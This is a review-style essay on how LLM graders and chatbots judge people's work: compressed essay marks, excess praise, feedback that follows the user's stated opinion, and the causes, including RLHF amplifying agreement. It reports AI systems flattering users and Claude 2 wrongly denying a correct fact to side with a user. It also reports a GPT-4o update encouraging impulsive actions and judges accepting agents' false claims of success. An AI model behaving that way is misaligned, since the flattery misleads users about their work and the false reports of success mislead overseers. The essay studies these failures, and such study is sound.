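The newest models may agree with humans much better than these figures suggest. Rangel and Davalos also gave 50 of their essays to four Claude models. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a weighted kappa of 0.75 and Opus 5.5 reached 0.73, about the same as the agreement between two human raters on the full collection. The best open-weight model scored 0.61 on the same 50 essays. With so few essays, the uncertainty is large (0.59 to 0.85 for Fable), and a model with a high kappa could still grade slightly higher or lower than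 humans on average.

### Can compression explain both findings?

Suppose that a judge pulls every mark towards one fixed point, the pivot:

judge's mark = pivot + slope × (teacher's mark − pivot)

If the slope is below 1, work below the pivot gains marks and work above it loses them. Averaging over a class gives the offset:

offset = (1 − slope) × (pivot − class average)

The same judge is then lenient with a class that averages below the pivot and harsh with one that averages above it.

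Corsi and colleagues' data give realistic numbers for this. When they combined the three models' marks, the slope was 0.27, and the errors changed from positive to negative at a human mark of about 60. For five invented students, the formula gives these marks:

| Teacher's mark | Degree class | LLM's mark | Degree class | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Fail | 53 | Lower second | +18 |
| 45 | Third | 56 | Lower second | +11 |
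| 55 | Lower second | 59 | Lower second | +4 |
| 65 | Upper second | 61 | Upper second | −4 |
| 75 | First | 64 | Upper second | −11 |

This judge would appear 11 marks too generous if tested only on the first three students, and nearly 4 marks too harsh if tested only on the last three.

The actual errors were close to this pattern. The models gave about 12 marks too many to work that humans had marked below 50, and about 12 too few to Firsts. Regression to the mean explains some of the low slope. But the models' marks were also less spread out than the human marks at every university, whereas a fair marker as noisy as the humans would have given marks about as spread out as theirs.

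The American school essays fit this pattern too. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, the models gave an average of 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1, and 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6. A straight line through those two points puts the pivot, where model and human scores match, at about 2.8. That is close to the sample's human average of 2.9, so a typical model should have almost no offset, and the average offset over all 18 models was −0.08. Part of the pattern at the ends is unavoidable, because any error on an essay that humans scored 1 can only be upwards.

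The formula is worse at predicting the size of an offset. Cambridge students had the highest marks of the three universities, averaging 67.7, so with a pivot of 60, the formula predicts that the models would mark them 5.6 points too low. The combined marks were only 2.5 points too low, about the same as at the other two universities. This is probably because the prompts included how often each university awarded each grade, which may have raised the pivot for Cambridge.

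The pivot can also be near the top of the scale instead of the middle. Seßler and colleagues fitted a line to o1's overall scores, and the line's intercept of 2.3 implies a slope of about 0.58 and a pivot near 5.5 on a scale that ends at 6. So o1 compressed the scores and was also generous to nearly every story, including good ones. In Kay and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 Instant's 11-mark swing looks like the result of a pivot that moved with the set-up.

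Compression therefore predicts which students in a class will gain or lose marks better than it predicts whether the class average will be too high. If every model and prompt can have its own pivot, the formula can fit any average after the fact. The slope also has exceptions, including two of Sunkavalli's four English essay sets. On one of Mathew and colleagues' sets, Llama 3 and Llama 4 scored the weakest essays about the same as the humans did and most of the others lower.

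### Spelling, content and length

In the German study, o1's average scores for the nine criteria were much further apart than the teachers', whereas a general tendency to score towards the middle should bring averages closer together. The teachers' averages all lay between 3.43 and 3.99, while o1's ranged from 2.91 for spelling and punctuation to 5.19 for the logic of the plot. Compared with the teachers, o1 was 1.26 points more generous about plot and 0.52 points stricter about spelling, although with only 20 stories the spelling difference could be due to chance.

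Kucia and colleagues found a similar split in a much larger sample. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar 1.04 points below the human raters on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 below. On another collection, it scored language half a point too low and content slightly too high. Kay and colleagues also found their widest average gap on content, where GPT-4o gave 16 marks too many in one set-up.

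The rubric influences whether the total mark is high or low, which helps explain why the studies disagree. Five of the six criteria in one of Kucia and colleagues' collections concern language, and every model was harsh there. Five of the nine criteria in the German study concern content, where GPT-4o and o1 were most generous.

It is less clear why models are stricter about language. Kucia and colleagues suggest that a model without information about the writer may apply the standard of an ideal native speaker. That could be part of the reason, but o1 was told that a 13-year-old had written each story and still gave low marks for spelling. Spelling mistakes may also be easier for a model to find than a weak plot or a thin argument, which takes more understanding to notice.

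Compression also doesn't explain why the models' scores are less correlated with essay length than human scores are. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, the human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with 0.42 for the median model. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. Compressing the scores would leave the order of the essays mostly unchanged, so it can't account for such a large difference in rank correlation.

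Some of the models' apparent leniency towards short essays may come from applying the rubric better than the human raters did. Long essays often contain more developed ideas, but a tired rater could also reward length for its own sake. The pattern isn't universal, since on one collection of essays by learners of English, Llama 3.1 70B's scores followed length more closely than the human scores did.

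### What the errors do to students

When a student is failing, compression usually hides it. In the worked example, an essay that deserves a fail gets a lower second, so a student who relied on the model's mark for a draft would have no reason to ask for help.

A judge whose marks fall in a narrow range can pass nearly everyone or fail nearly everyone, depending on which side of the pass mark its scores cluster. In the UK example the pass mark is 40, far below the marks the models usually give. On one of Sunkavalli's English essay sets it was 4 out of 6, and most of the judges gave scores below it. For the median judge, 66 per cent of all the essays had been passed by a trained rater but failed by the judge. When the other trained rater took the judge's place, the figure was 4 per cent.

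LLMs undermark top students more consistently. In Corsi and colleagues' main test at Manchester Metropolitan University, 26 per cent of the assignments had earned a First, and the combined LLM marks for those were 13.8 too low on average. The median open-weight model gave a matching score to only 3 per cent of the school essays that human raters had scored 5 or 6.

The class average can still look accurate. Kimi-K2.6, one of the models Rangel and Davalos tested, had an offset of −0.01. Differences between classes also shrink. With slopes like those in the UK study, a class that improves by 10 marks would appear to improve by about 3.

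Conversely, a change of model can create an apparent difference where none exists. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower, out of 1,000, than Sonnet 4.5 had. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 mid-year, its pupils' writing would appear to have become much worse.

As with peer reviewers, a second LLM marker would probably repeat many of the first one's errors. The three models Corsi and colleagues tested all erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

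The University of Cambridge (2026) reports that the project's researchers are more cautious. They want a human to decide every final mark, and suggest that large gaps between the AI and human marks could flag work for another look. But with marks this compressed, most of the flags would fall on the best and worst work, whether or not the human marker had made a mistake. The human mark alone explained 62 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' errors. It would make more sense to flag gaps that are unusual for work with the same human mark, such as an essay that the teacher gave 75 and the model gave 50.

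## Do LLMs praise people's work more than it deserves?

LLMs often praise people's work more than human annotators think it deserves, especially when the work has no single right answer. In one test, annotators found the praise excessive in about 50 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies to moral arguments, but in 1 per cent or fewer of its replies to chemistry and economics answers. LLMs also give warmer feedback on the same text when the user says they like it. It is less clear how much harm the praise itself does, partly because flattering feedback often also leaves out useful information.

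### Feedback that follows the user's opinion

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems. They repeated each request with an added sentence saying that the user liked the text, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 compared each new comment with the original comment and picked the more positive one. Feedback tended to be more positive when the user said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when they said they disliked it.

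One of the texts correctly explained that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. Claude 2 called this "a strong scientific argument" when the user liked it. When the user disliked it, Claude 2 wrote that it rested on "a flawed premise" and wrongly denied that sunlight contains all those colours. Sycophancy can therefore make feedback too harsh as well as too lenient.

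Those assistants are long out of date, but Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran the same test on GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how often the added sentence made the feedback more positive, with GPT-4o as the judge. Fifty per cent would mean no effect.

| Added sentence | Default model | Model told to be objective |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the text | 94.7% | 65.2% |
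| "I wrote" the text | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" the text | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" the text | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Telling the model to put accuracy above agreement greatly weakened the effect of a user liking a text. It weakened the effect of dislike much less, and a user's dislike still made the feedback more negative in 93 per cent of comparisons.

These figures show how consistent the effect is, not how large, because Naveed and Fain left out ties and counted even a slightly warmer comment as more positive. Neither study compared the feedback with an expert's, so the results don't show which comment was closer to what the text deserved.

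Newer models still flatter people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested how 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, respond to people's decisions rather than their work. Every model flattered users on average, with no significant trend over time.

LLMs also criticise users less than they criticise third parties. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, presenting each post once as a stranger's story and once as the user's own. When a model had criticised the stranger, it dropped the criticism for the user in 28 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, because only the version about a stranger asked for an opinion.

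### Measuring excess praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, developed a measure that compares the praise in a reply with the praise that the situation warrants. They define praise as a positive evaluation of a person, of how the person worked or of the result. Sympathy ("I understand why you feel that way") and encouragement ("keep trying") don't count. An LLM finds the sentences that contain praise and rates the strength of each from 0 to 1:

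observed praise = sum of the strengths of the praising sentences

The warranted amount depends on how the work compares with what one would expect from that person:

gap = quality of the work − expected ability of the person

Both run from 0 to 1. A right answer to a mathematics question has a quality of 1 and a wrong one 0, while a moral argument gets its score on a rubric. Expected ability is an estimate of how well such a person would do on the test. Two of the researchers then labelled the praise in 1,000 replies as warranted or excessive, and the team fitted a curve to part of these labels:

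warranted praise = 3.215 ÷ (1 + e^(1.335 − 4.231 × gap))

excess praise = observed praise − warranted praise, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose an engineer solves a school word problem, and the model replies with two sentences of praise, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.7, so the observed praise is 1.2. GPT-5.4 estimated that an engineer would get 99 per cent of such problems right, so the gap is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The warranted praise is 3.215 ÷ (1 + e^1.293) = 0.69, which leaves an excess of 0.51. The table shows the results for other people who get the same reply. The quality of the therapist's argument is invented, but the expected abilities are GPT-5.4's estimates.

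| Person and work | Quality | Expected ability | Warranted praise | Excess praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, right answer | 1 | 0.08 | 2.98 | 0 |
| Engineer, right answer | 1 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Five-year-old, wrong answer | 0 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Therapist, weak moral argument | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 1.09 |

The full measure is a weighted sum of the excess praise for the person, the process and the result, with weights between 0.15 and 0.33. The engineer's reply would score between 0.08 and 0.17. The fitting procedure was designed to put excessive replies above 0.05, so this one would count as excessive.

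The measure depends only on the gap between the work and what was expected, so the engineer's right answer warrants little more praise than the child's wrong one. Work that exactly meets expectations always warrants a praise score of 0.67, whether it is brilliant or poor. The measure therefore doesn't show whether a model rates work higher than an expert would. It could count a reply as excessive praise for accurately calling a professor's excellent proof excellent.

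### Where the excess occurs

Vennemeyer and colleagues applied the measure to four models, using 13,200 combinations of a person, a piece of work and a prompt.

| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excess praise | Excess praise for moral arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 67.7% |

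One of GPT-5.4's published figures is probably wrong. Its overall rate of excess praise is listed as 15.1 per cent. Half of the messages ended with "What do you think?", and the rate was 15.2 per cent with that question and 7.1 per cent without it, which averages to 11.2 per cent. For the other three models, the overall figure matches the average of the two rates. Claude's apparent lead over GPT-5.4 is therefore unreliable, but the question made excess praise more common in every model.

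The type of work mattered more than the choice between these two models. The human annotators found excessive praise in these shares of replies:

| Work | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral arguments | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| "Profound" sentences | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| School mathematics | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| Chemistry | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Economics | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The automatic measure exaggerates this contrast for Claude. It found excess praise in 41.9 per cent of replies to moral arguments but only 0.3 per cent for chemistry and 1.3 per cent for economics. The annotators labelled far fewer replies, so chance could explain part of the difference between their results and the automatic measure's.

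A likely reason for the contrast is that a model can check a chemistry answer and reply that it is right or wrong, while a moral argument leaves more room for words like "nuanced" and "insightful". Praise for insight was the most common kind in all four models and the most often excessive. Praise for completing a task was excessive much less often.

The "profound" sentences sounded wise but meant almost nothing. One was "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it had "a poetic, contemplative quality" and called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" "genuinely interesting". However, the message said that the user had written each sentence and thought it profound. Some of the praise may therefore have been a reaction to the user's opinion, as in the 2023 experiment, rather than a failure to notice that the sentence was empty.

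Praise also varied less than it should have, much like the compressed marks that LLMs give essays. GPT-5.4's praise averaged 0.43 in the tenth of cases that warranted the least, where 0.04 was warranted, and 1.87 in the tenth that warranted the most, where 8.12 was warranted. The warranted figures are summed over the three kinds of praise, and 8.12 is only a loose estimate because the labels recorded excessive praise but not insufficient praise.

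### Is "excessive" only a matter of taste?

Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no neutral standard for how much praise is too much, and that a tutor for children might reasonably praise more than an adviser to experts. To see whether outsiders would recognise excessive praise, they gave the replies to two American schoolteachers with more than 30 years of classroom experience. The teachers received a definition of praise but no training in the measure.

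The teachers agreed with each other less (kappa 0.581) than did the two researchers, who had developed the guidelines (0.742). Agreement between teachers and researchers averaged 0.454. If each teacher called about 18 per cent of replies excessive, roughly the researchers' rate, a kappa of 0.581 means that they gave the same label to about 88 per cent of all replies, but agreed on only about half of those that at least one teacher called excessive.

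People recognise excessive praise but disagree a lot about where it begins, so an overall rate such as 15 per cent depends heavily on who sets the standard. The contrast between moral arguments and economics answers is more reliable, because a somewhat stricter or looser standard would probably not close such a large gap.

The measure also predicted the teachers' labels fairly well. When an excessive reply and an appropriate one are picked at random, the excessive one scores higher 84 per cent of the time by the teachers' labels and 92 per cent by the researchers', compared with 50 per cent by chance. Adding up the praise without considering the person or the work gives 76 and 85 per cent, so the amount of praise accounts for most of the measure's accuracy. GPT-5.4 was poor at detecting this kind of flattery, reaching only 70 per cent on both sets of labels when asked to rate excessive praise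 directly.

Another objection is that generous feedback helps people learn. *An AI chatbot's feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment in which 93 college students studied the heart and circulation with a chatbot. After each module, the students rated their understanding, and the chatbot then encouraged them, asked them to reflect on their learning, or gave a neutral message suggesting a break. Students who got encouragement remembered more facts than those who got the neutral message. Students who were asked to reflect remembered facts as well as those who were encouraged, and were better than both other groups at applying what they had learned.

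This is evidence that the chatbot encouraged students rather than inflated its praise. It responded to how well students thought they had understood, and didn't overstate the quality of any work. A chatbot can encourage a struggling student without calling a weak essay strong.

Under the tutor guidance in *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025), praise should be sincere, earned and specific, and a bare "great job" doesn't get full credit. LLMs seem less selective. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026), every model tested included general praise in all 35 pieces of feedback. Some of it was probably deserved, but students can't judge the quality of their work from praise that everyone receives.

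### Effects on revision, confidence and learning

*Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) found that praise-heavy feedback made students worse at correcting their mistakes. In the experiment, 321 Japanese high-school students answered biology questions and received feedback that GPT-5 had written in six styles. After plain feedback, 64.2 per cent of students who had answered wrongly got the question right on their next try. The rate was significantly lower after feedback with added praise and encouragement, and the odds that students would call this feedback trustworthy were about 40 per cent lower.

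Praise may not have directly caused the worse results. More than half of the praise-heavy comments gave no concrete guidance on what to revise, so students had less advice to act on. Two styles that added revision steps or advanced facts instead of praise also did significantly worse than plain feedback, which suggests that extra material of any kind could distract students. For someone using a chatbot, though, it makes little difference whether praise is harmful in itself or only takes the place of advice.

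Naveed and Fain found no evidence that flattering feedback made people's revisions worse. In their study, 198 adults drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from GPT-5.4-mini, which either ran with its default behavior or was told to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering. People with the objective version added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. But quality rose by similar amounts in all four groups, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

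The experiment could have missed a modest effect. The comparison between the objective and default versions is uncertain enough to allow for an advantage of up to 0.18 points, more than half the average gain. An LLM graded the emails, and if it bunched its scores together, as many essay markers do, real differences would be harder to see. Short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours may also leave little room for improvement.

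A chatbot that praises every draft can make a student more confident without giving them any information about their work. Suppose the student thinks a draft has an even chance of being good. If a teacher praises 90 per cent of good drafts and 30 per cent of bad ones, the teacher's praise should raise the student's estimate to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 per cent. The chatbot's praise should leave the estimate at 50 per cent, but a student who treats it like the teacher's will raise it to 75 per cent.

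Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person will make this kind of mistake if they don't know that the evidence was chosen to suit their belief. They tested this on 557 people who had to guess the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. The rule was that every number is even, but someone might guess that the numbers go up by two. Seeing 8-10-12 next would seem to confirm that guess, although it fits both rules. Seeing 2-8-14 would disprove the guess, because it fits only the real rule.

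When the chatbot showed people random sequences that fitted a hidden rule, 29.5 per cent of them discovered the rule. With the default GPT-5.1, only 5.9 per cent did, and people's confidence rose about as much as it did with a version told to confirm their guesses. With a version told to praise people's thinking, but not told which sequences to show, 11.8 per cent discovered the rule. Praise therefore doesn't seem to have made the default model's results worse, and the choice of sequences probably mattered more.

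Agreeable chatbots can also raise people's opinion of themselves. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, cited by Batista and Griffiths, people rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic after talking to one. The conversations were about opinions, so the experiments don't show that praising an essay makes its author overrate it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that repeated flattery would lead to lasting overconfidence, but the experiments on revision and rule-finding measured only immediate effects.

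People don't necessarily welcome a less flattering model. In a separate experiment by Naveed and Fain, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version about 0.8 points less respectful than the default and 0.5 points less trustworthy. The two flattering versions scored no higher than the default.

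## What makes an LLM judge lenient?

An LLM judge sometimes gives bad work a high score because it misses the faults, and sometimes because it finds them but doesn't lower the score. The best-supported causes of lenient scores are missed faults and scales whose points have no fixed meaning. The best-supported cause of flattering feedback to users is training on people's preferences.

Five explanations make different predictions about when leniency should appear:

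| Explanation | Leniency should be worst when | It should shrink when |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't find the fault | The judge couldn't do the task itself | The judge has a correct answer to compare with |
| Preference training rewarded agreeable answers | The user wrote the work or likes it | A stranger wrote it |
| The model copies human rating habits | People also rate generously | An objective standard exists |
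| The judge takes fluent writing for quality | Weak work is well written | The same content is in plain or clumsy prose |
| The prompt and scale shape the score | The scale is vague | The prompt asks for stricter scores |

### Missing the fault

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they get wrong themselves. Six models answered 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts labelled each of the 1,200 answers, with a correct solution to work from. Five of the models then graded the answers. The table shows their agreement with the analysts (kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

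| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions they couldn't answer themselves than on questions they could. Agreement was only moderate even on the questions they could answer. The questions a judge gets wrong are probably harder than the rest, but a human-written reference raised agreement on them to between 0.55 and 0.72, so they can be graded.

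Low agreement doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh, though. A judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones could just as well reject everything, and Zhou and colleagues' judges did reject about half of the right answers to the hardest problems. Leniency must therefore have some cause besides this inability.

A judge may be lenient because it makes the same mistake as the answer it is grading. MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference solution, written by GPT-4, has a sign error that turns −3 − 3 into 3 − 3, so it gives the area as 0 instead of 3. A judge that makes the same error will accept 0 and reject 3. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 solutions they checked were wrong or inconsistent. The judges they tested also accepted their own wrong answers more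 often than other models' wrong answers, which is what shared mistakes would produce. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference solution or used one it had written.

Another possibility is that the judge says "yes" by default. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model answered "yes" every time. But a language model scores each possible next word before choosing one, and the lead of "yes" over "no" was usually larger for valid conclusions. In a randomly chosen pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger lead 89 per cent of the time. Requiring a larger lead before accepting a conclusion raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

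That model appeared unable to do the task mostly because its cut-off was badly placed. Larger models in the same family were over 90 per cent accurate when they had to choose one of the two words, so few current judges are likely to say "yes" to everything. Jain and colleagues' judges accepted most invalid comments on students' code. A milder form of the cut-off problem could explain some of that leniency, but testing this would require the judges' scores for each word.

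Some lenient judges find the faults but give them too little weight. In Fichtl and colleagues' peer-review test, GPT-5 found the human reviewers' concerns about as well as another human did, allowing for length, but its scores were still much too high. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that examined code that destroys information about errors and called it a safety feature. A human expert gave the code 1 out of 5. More skill at finding faults wouldn't have helped in either case.

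### Training on people's preferences

Developers train many chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with a high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how this process can turn a small bias in people's choices into a large one in the chatbot.

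Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One answer agrees and another corrects the mistake. The usual statistical model of such comparisons, called Bradley-Terry, sets the rewards so that:

reward for agreeing − reward for correcting = log(share of raters who prefer agreeing ÷ share who prefer correcting)

If 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. With many possible answers, the average of these logarithms over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer determines which kind gets the higher average reward. Correcting answers can therefore get the higher average reward even if most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. This happens, for example, if 60 per cent prefer agreement in nine pairs but only 2 per cent do in a tenth, which makes the average slightly negative.

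Training then raises the reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is:

new chance of an answer = old chance × e^(β × reward) ÷ a constant that makes the chances add up to 1

Here β is the strength of the training. If every answer that agrees with the user has a reward 0.41 higher than every answer that corrects them, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 when β is 1 and by 7.6 when β is 5. A model that agreed 30 per cent of the time before training would then agree 39 or 76 per cent of the time. The effect is small if the model rarely agreed before training, since a rate of 1 per cent would rise only to 7 per cent even when β is 5.

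Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The correcting answers had the higher average reward on most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher on a substantial minority, about 30 to 40 per cent.

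Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on questions where the reward favoured it, and less common on the others. This supports the claim that training amplifies a bias already in the reward, though the equations assume unlimited data and perfect training, and the experiments didn't trace the bias back to the raters.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the same person asks the question and rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings from the same people who asked the questions.

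OpenAI added those ratings as a reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

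OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests the company required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive.

This episode fits Shapira and colleagues' argument well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. Training the same model with and without the reward would show how much it contributed.

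Preference training explains lenient scoring less well. A judge that scores anonymous answers has no user to agree with, and Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with false beliefs rather than marking. In Corsi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 gave psychology assignments slightly lower marks than the human markers did, yet Vennemeyer and colleagues' annotators found its praise excessive in half of its replies to moral arguments. If preference training had made the model generous about everything, its marks should have been high too. The two studies used different work and standards, so the comparison is only suggestive.

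### Copying human raters

Human supervisors also avoid low ratings, so a model trained on human writing might have learned to avoid them too. Rilke and Sliwka tested GPT-5-mini on three kinds of ratings, each with a clearer standard than the one before.

In the first test, the model rated the chief executives of large US companies on a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". It gave about 60 per cent of them the middle rating and almost none the lowest. When told to sort them into fifths, it again put almost nobody in the bottom fifth and only 3.4 per cent in the second-lowest, and the average rating rose. When it rated five executives at once, it still put only 0.8 per cent in the bottom fifth.

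In the next test, GPT-5-mini wrote short job applications at five assigned levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model rated them without knowing the levels. On the scale with verbal labels, Rilke and Sliwka's fitted line gives a rating of about 2.3 for an application at level 1 and about 3.7 for one at level 3. But when the model rated five applications together and had to sort them into fifths, it put about 20 per cent in each group. It could therefore distinguish weak applications from strong ones, and much of the leniency came from how it used the scale. The size of that leniency is less certain, because the levels reflect GPT-5-mini's idea of a bad application, so its "bottom 20 per cent" may be better than the worst applications employers receive.

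The last test had an objective standard. Workers in an earlier experiment had typed out text from hard-to-read images on ten pages, and the model saw each worker's score on one page, along with the average and spread for all workers. Leniency disappeared when the model sorted the workers into fifths. When it used the scale with verbal labels, leniency was much weaker than in the other two tests, but 56.5 per cent of the ratings were still in the middle category.

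Rilke and Sliwka then compared the model with human supervisors who had rated the same workers from 0 to 100. The supervisors gave about 10 points more when the rating determined the worker's bonus. Telling the model that the rating determined the bonus changed its ratings by less than 0.1 points.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned its leniency from human writing about performance, which tends to be positive and to avoid harsh judgements. This is plausible, and it explains why the model chose the top two categories so much more often than the bottom two. A lack of information about an executive could justify the middle rating, but it would not produce that skew. However, Rilke and Sliwka did not test their explanation by changing the model's training data.

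Copying human generosity also doesn't fully explain leniency when the baseline is human. A model that copied it perfectly would give the same scores as human experts. Copying can make a judge more lenient than experts only if the writing it learned from is more generous than they are. Public writing about companies might be, since people tend to be more polite in public than in a confidential assessment. But I would expect the same habit to raise essay marks, and many models mark essays below the human average.

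### Taking fluent writing for quality

Fluent writing misleads some judges when they compare two answers. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models on pairs from LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer looks better. The judges agreed with the human choice only 45.6 per cent of the time, even after scoring each pair in both orders. On easy pairs, the median judge agreed 89 per cent of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer in the difficult pairs would have been right about 80 per cent of the time, so the judges seem to have favoured the longer answers.

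A confident claim of success can also mislead a judge. *OSReward* found that 27 judges of computer-using agents often accepted failed runs in which the agent declared the task complete. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. On the hardest cases, their average accuracy was 52 per cent.

When a judge scores one answer at a time, however, polishing the answer has a small effect. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10. They kept the content the same and changed cues such as tone, length, citations or a note about the author. Cues meant to make an answer look better raised scores by an average of 0.02 to 0.24 points, depending on the judge, while cues meant to make it look worse lowered them by 0.36 to 0.94. The main exception was a note that the answer had been carefully revised, which raised the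 scores of one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, by about 0.8 points.

The answers came from strong models and were probably well written, so polishing a clumsy answer might raise its score more. But most LLM reviewers score papers at least a point higher than humans do, so style can explain only a small part of that gap unless its effect is much larger on badly written papers.

### The prompt and the scale

Judges differ in which scores they favour. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score answers from 1 to 5 in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5, while GPT-4o favoured 4. Listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed between 20 and 46 per cent of individual scores, depending on the model and the test, but the distribution of scores stayed much the same for most models. The order of the rubric therefore mainly adds noise and doesn't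 make the judge much more lenient or harsh.

Adding an example answer had a larger effect. When the example came with a score between 1 and 4, three of the models tended to give similar scores to the answers they were judging. This suggests that the models had no fixed standard for each score and used the example as a guide.

Asking an LLM judge to mark more strictly can lower its average score a lot. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a strict prompt lowered the average for the same answers from about 8.5 to about 5.5. No experts scored those answers, so we can't say which average was fairer. But a three-point change is as large as most of the gaps between LLM and human peer reviewers, so the prompt's wording could account for much of a judge's offset.

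The prompt has less influence when a strong judge can check the answer. When *SLMJury* (2026) told judges to "give partial credit" and not to penalize minor errors, Llama 3.1 8B began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points across six such instructions.

This explanation accounts for harsh judges more easily than the other four do. If a scale point has no fixed meaning, a judge can set its standard too high as easily as too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found judges that gave lower scores than human raters did and seldom used the top levels. Possible reasons include reading the rubric too literally and not knowing the raters' unwritten conventions, but the data couldn't separate them. Like the pivot in the essay-marking formula, this explanation can fit almost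 any average after the fact, so it is useful only when someone changes the prompt and predicts which way the scores will move.

### Evidence from inside the models

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Xu and colleagues compared a judge's activations for the same answer with and without a misleading cue, and used the differences to find a direction in the activations associated with the biased score. Adding this direction to the activations for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back to nearly normal. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

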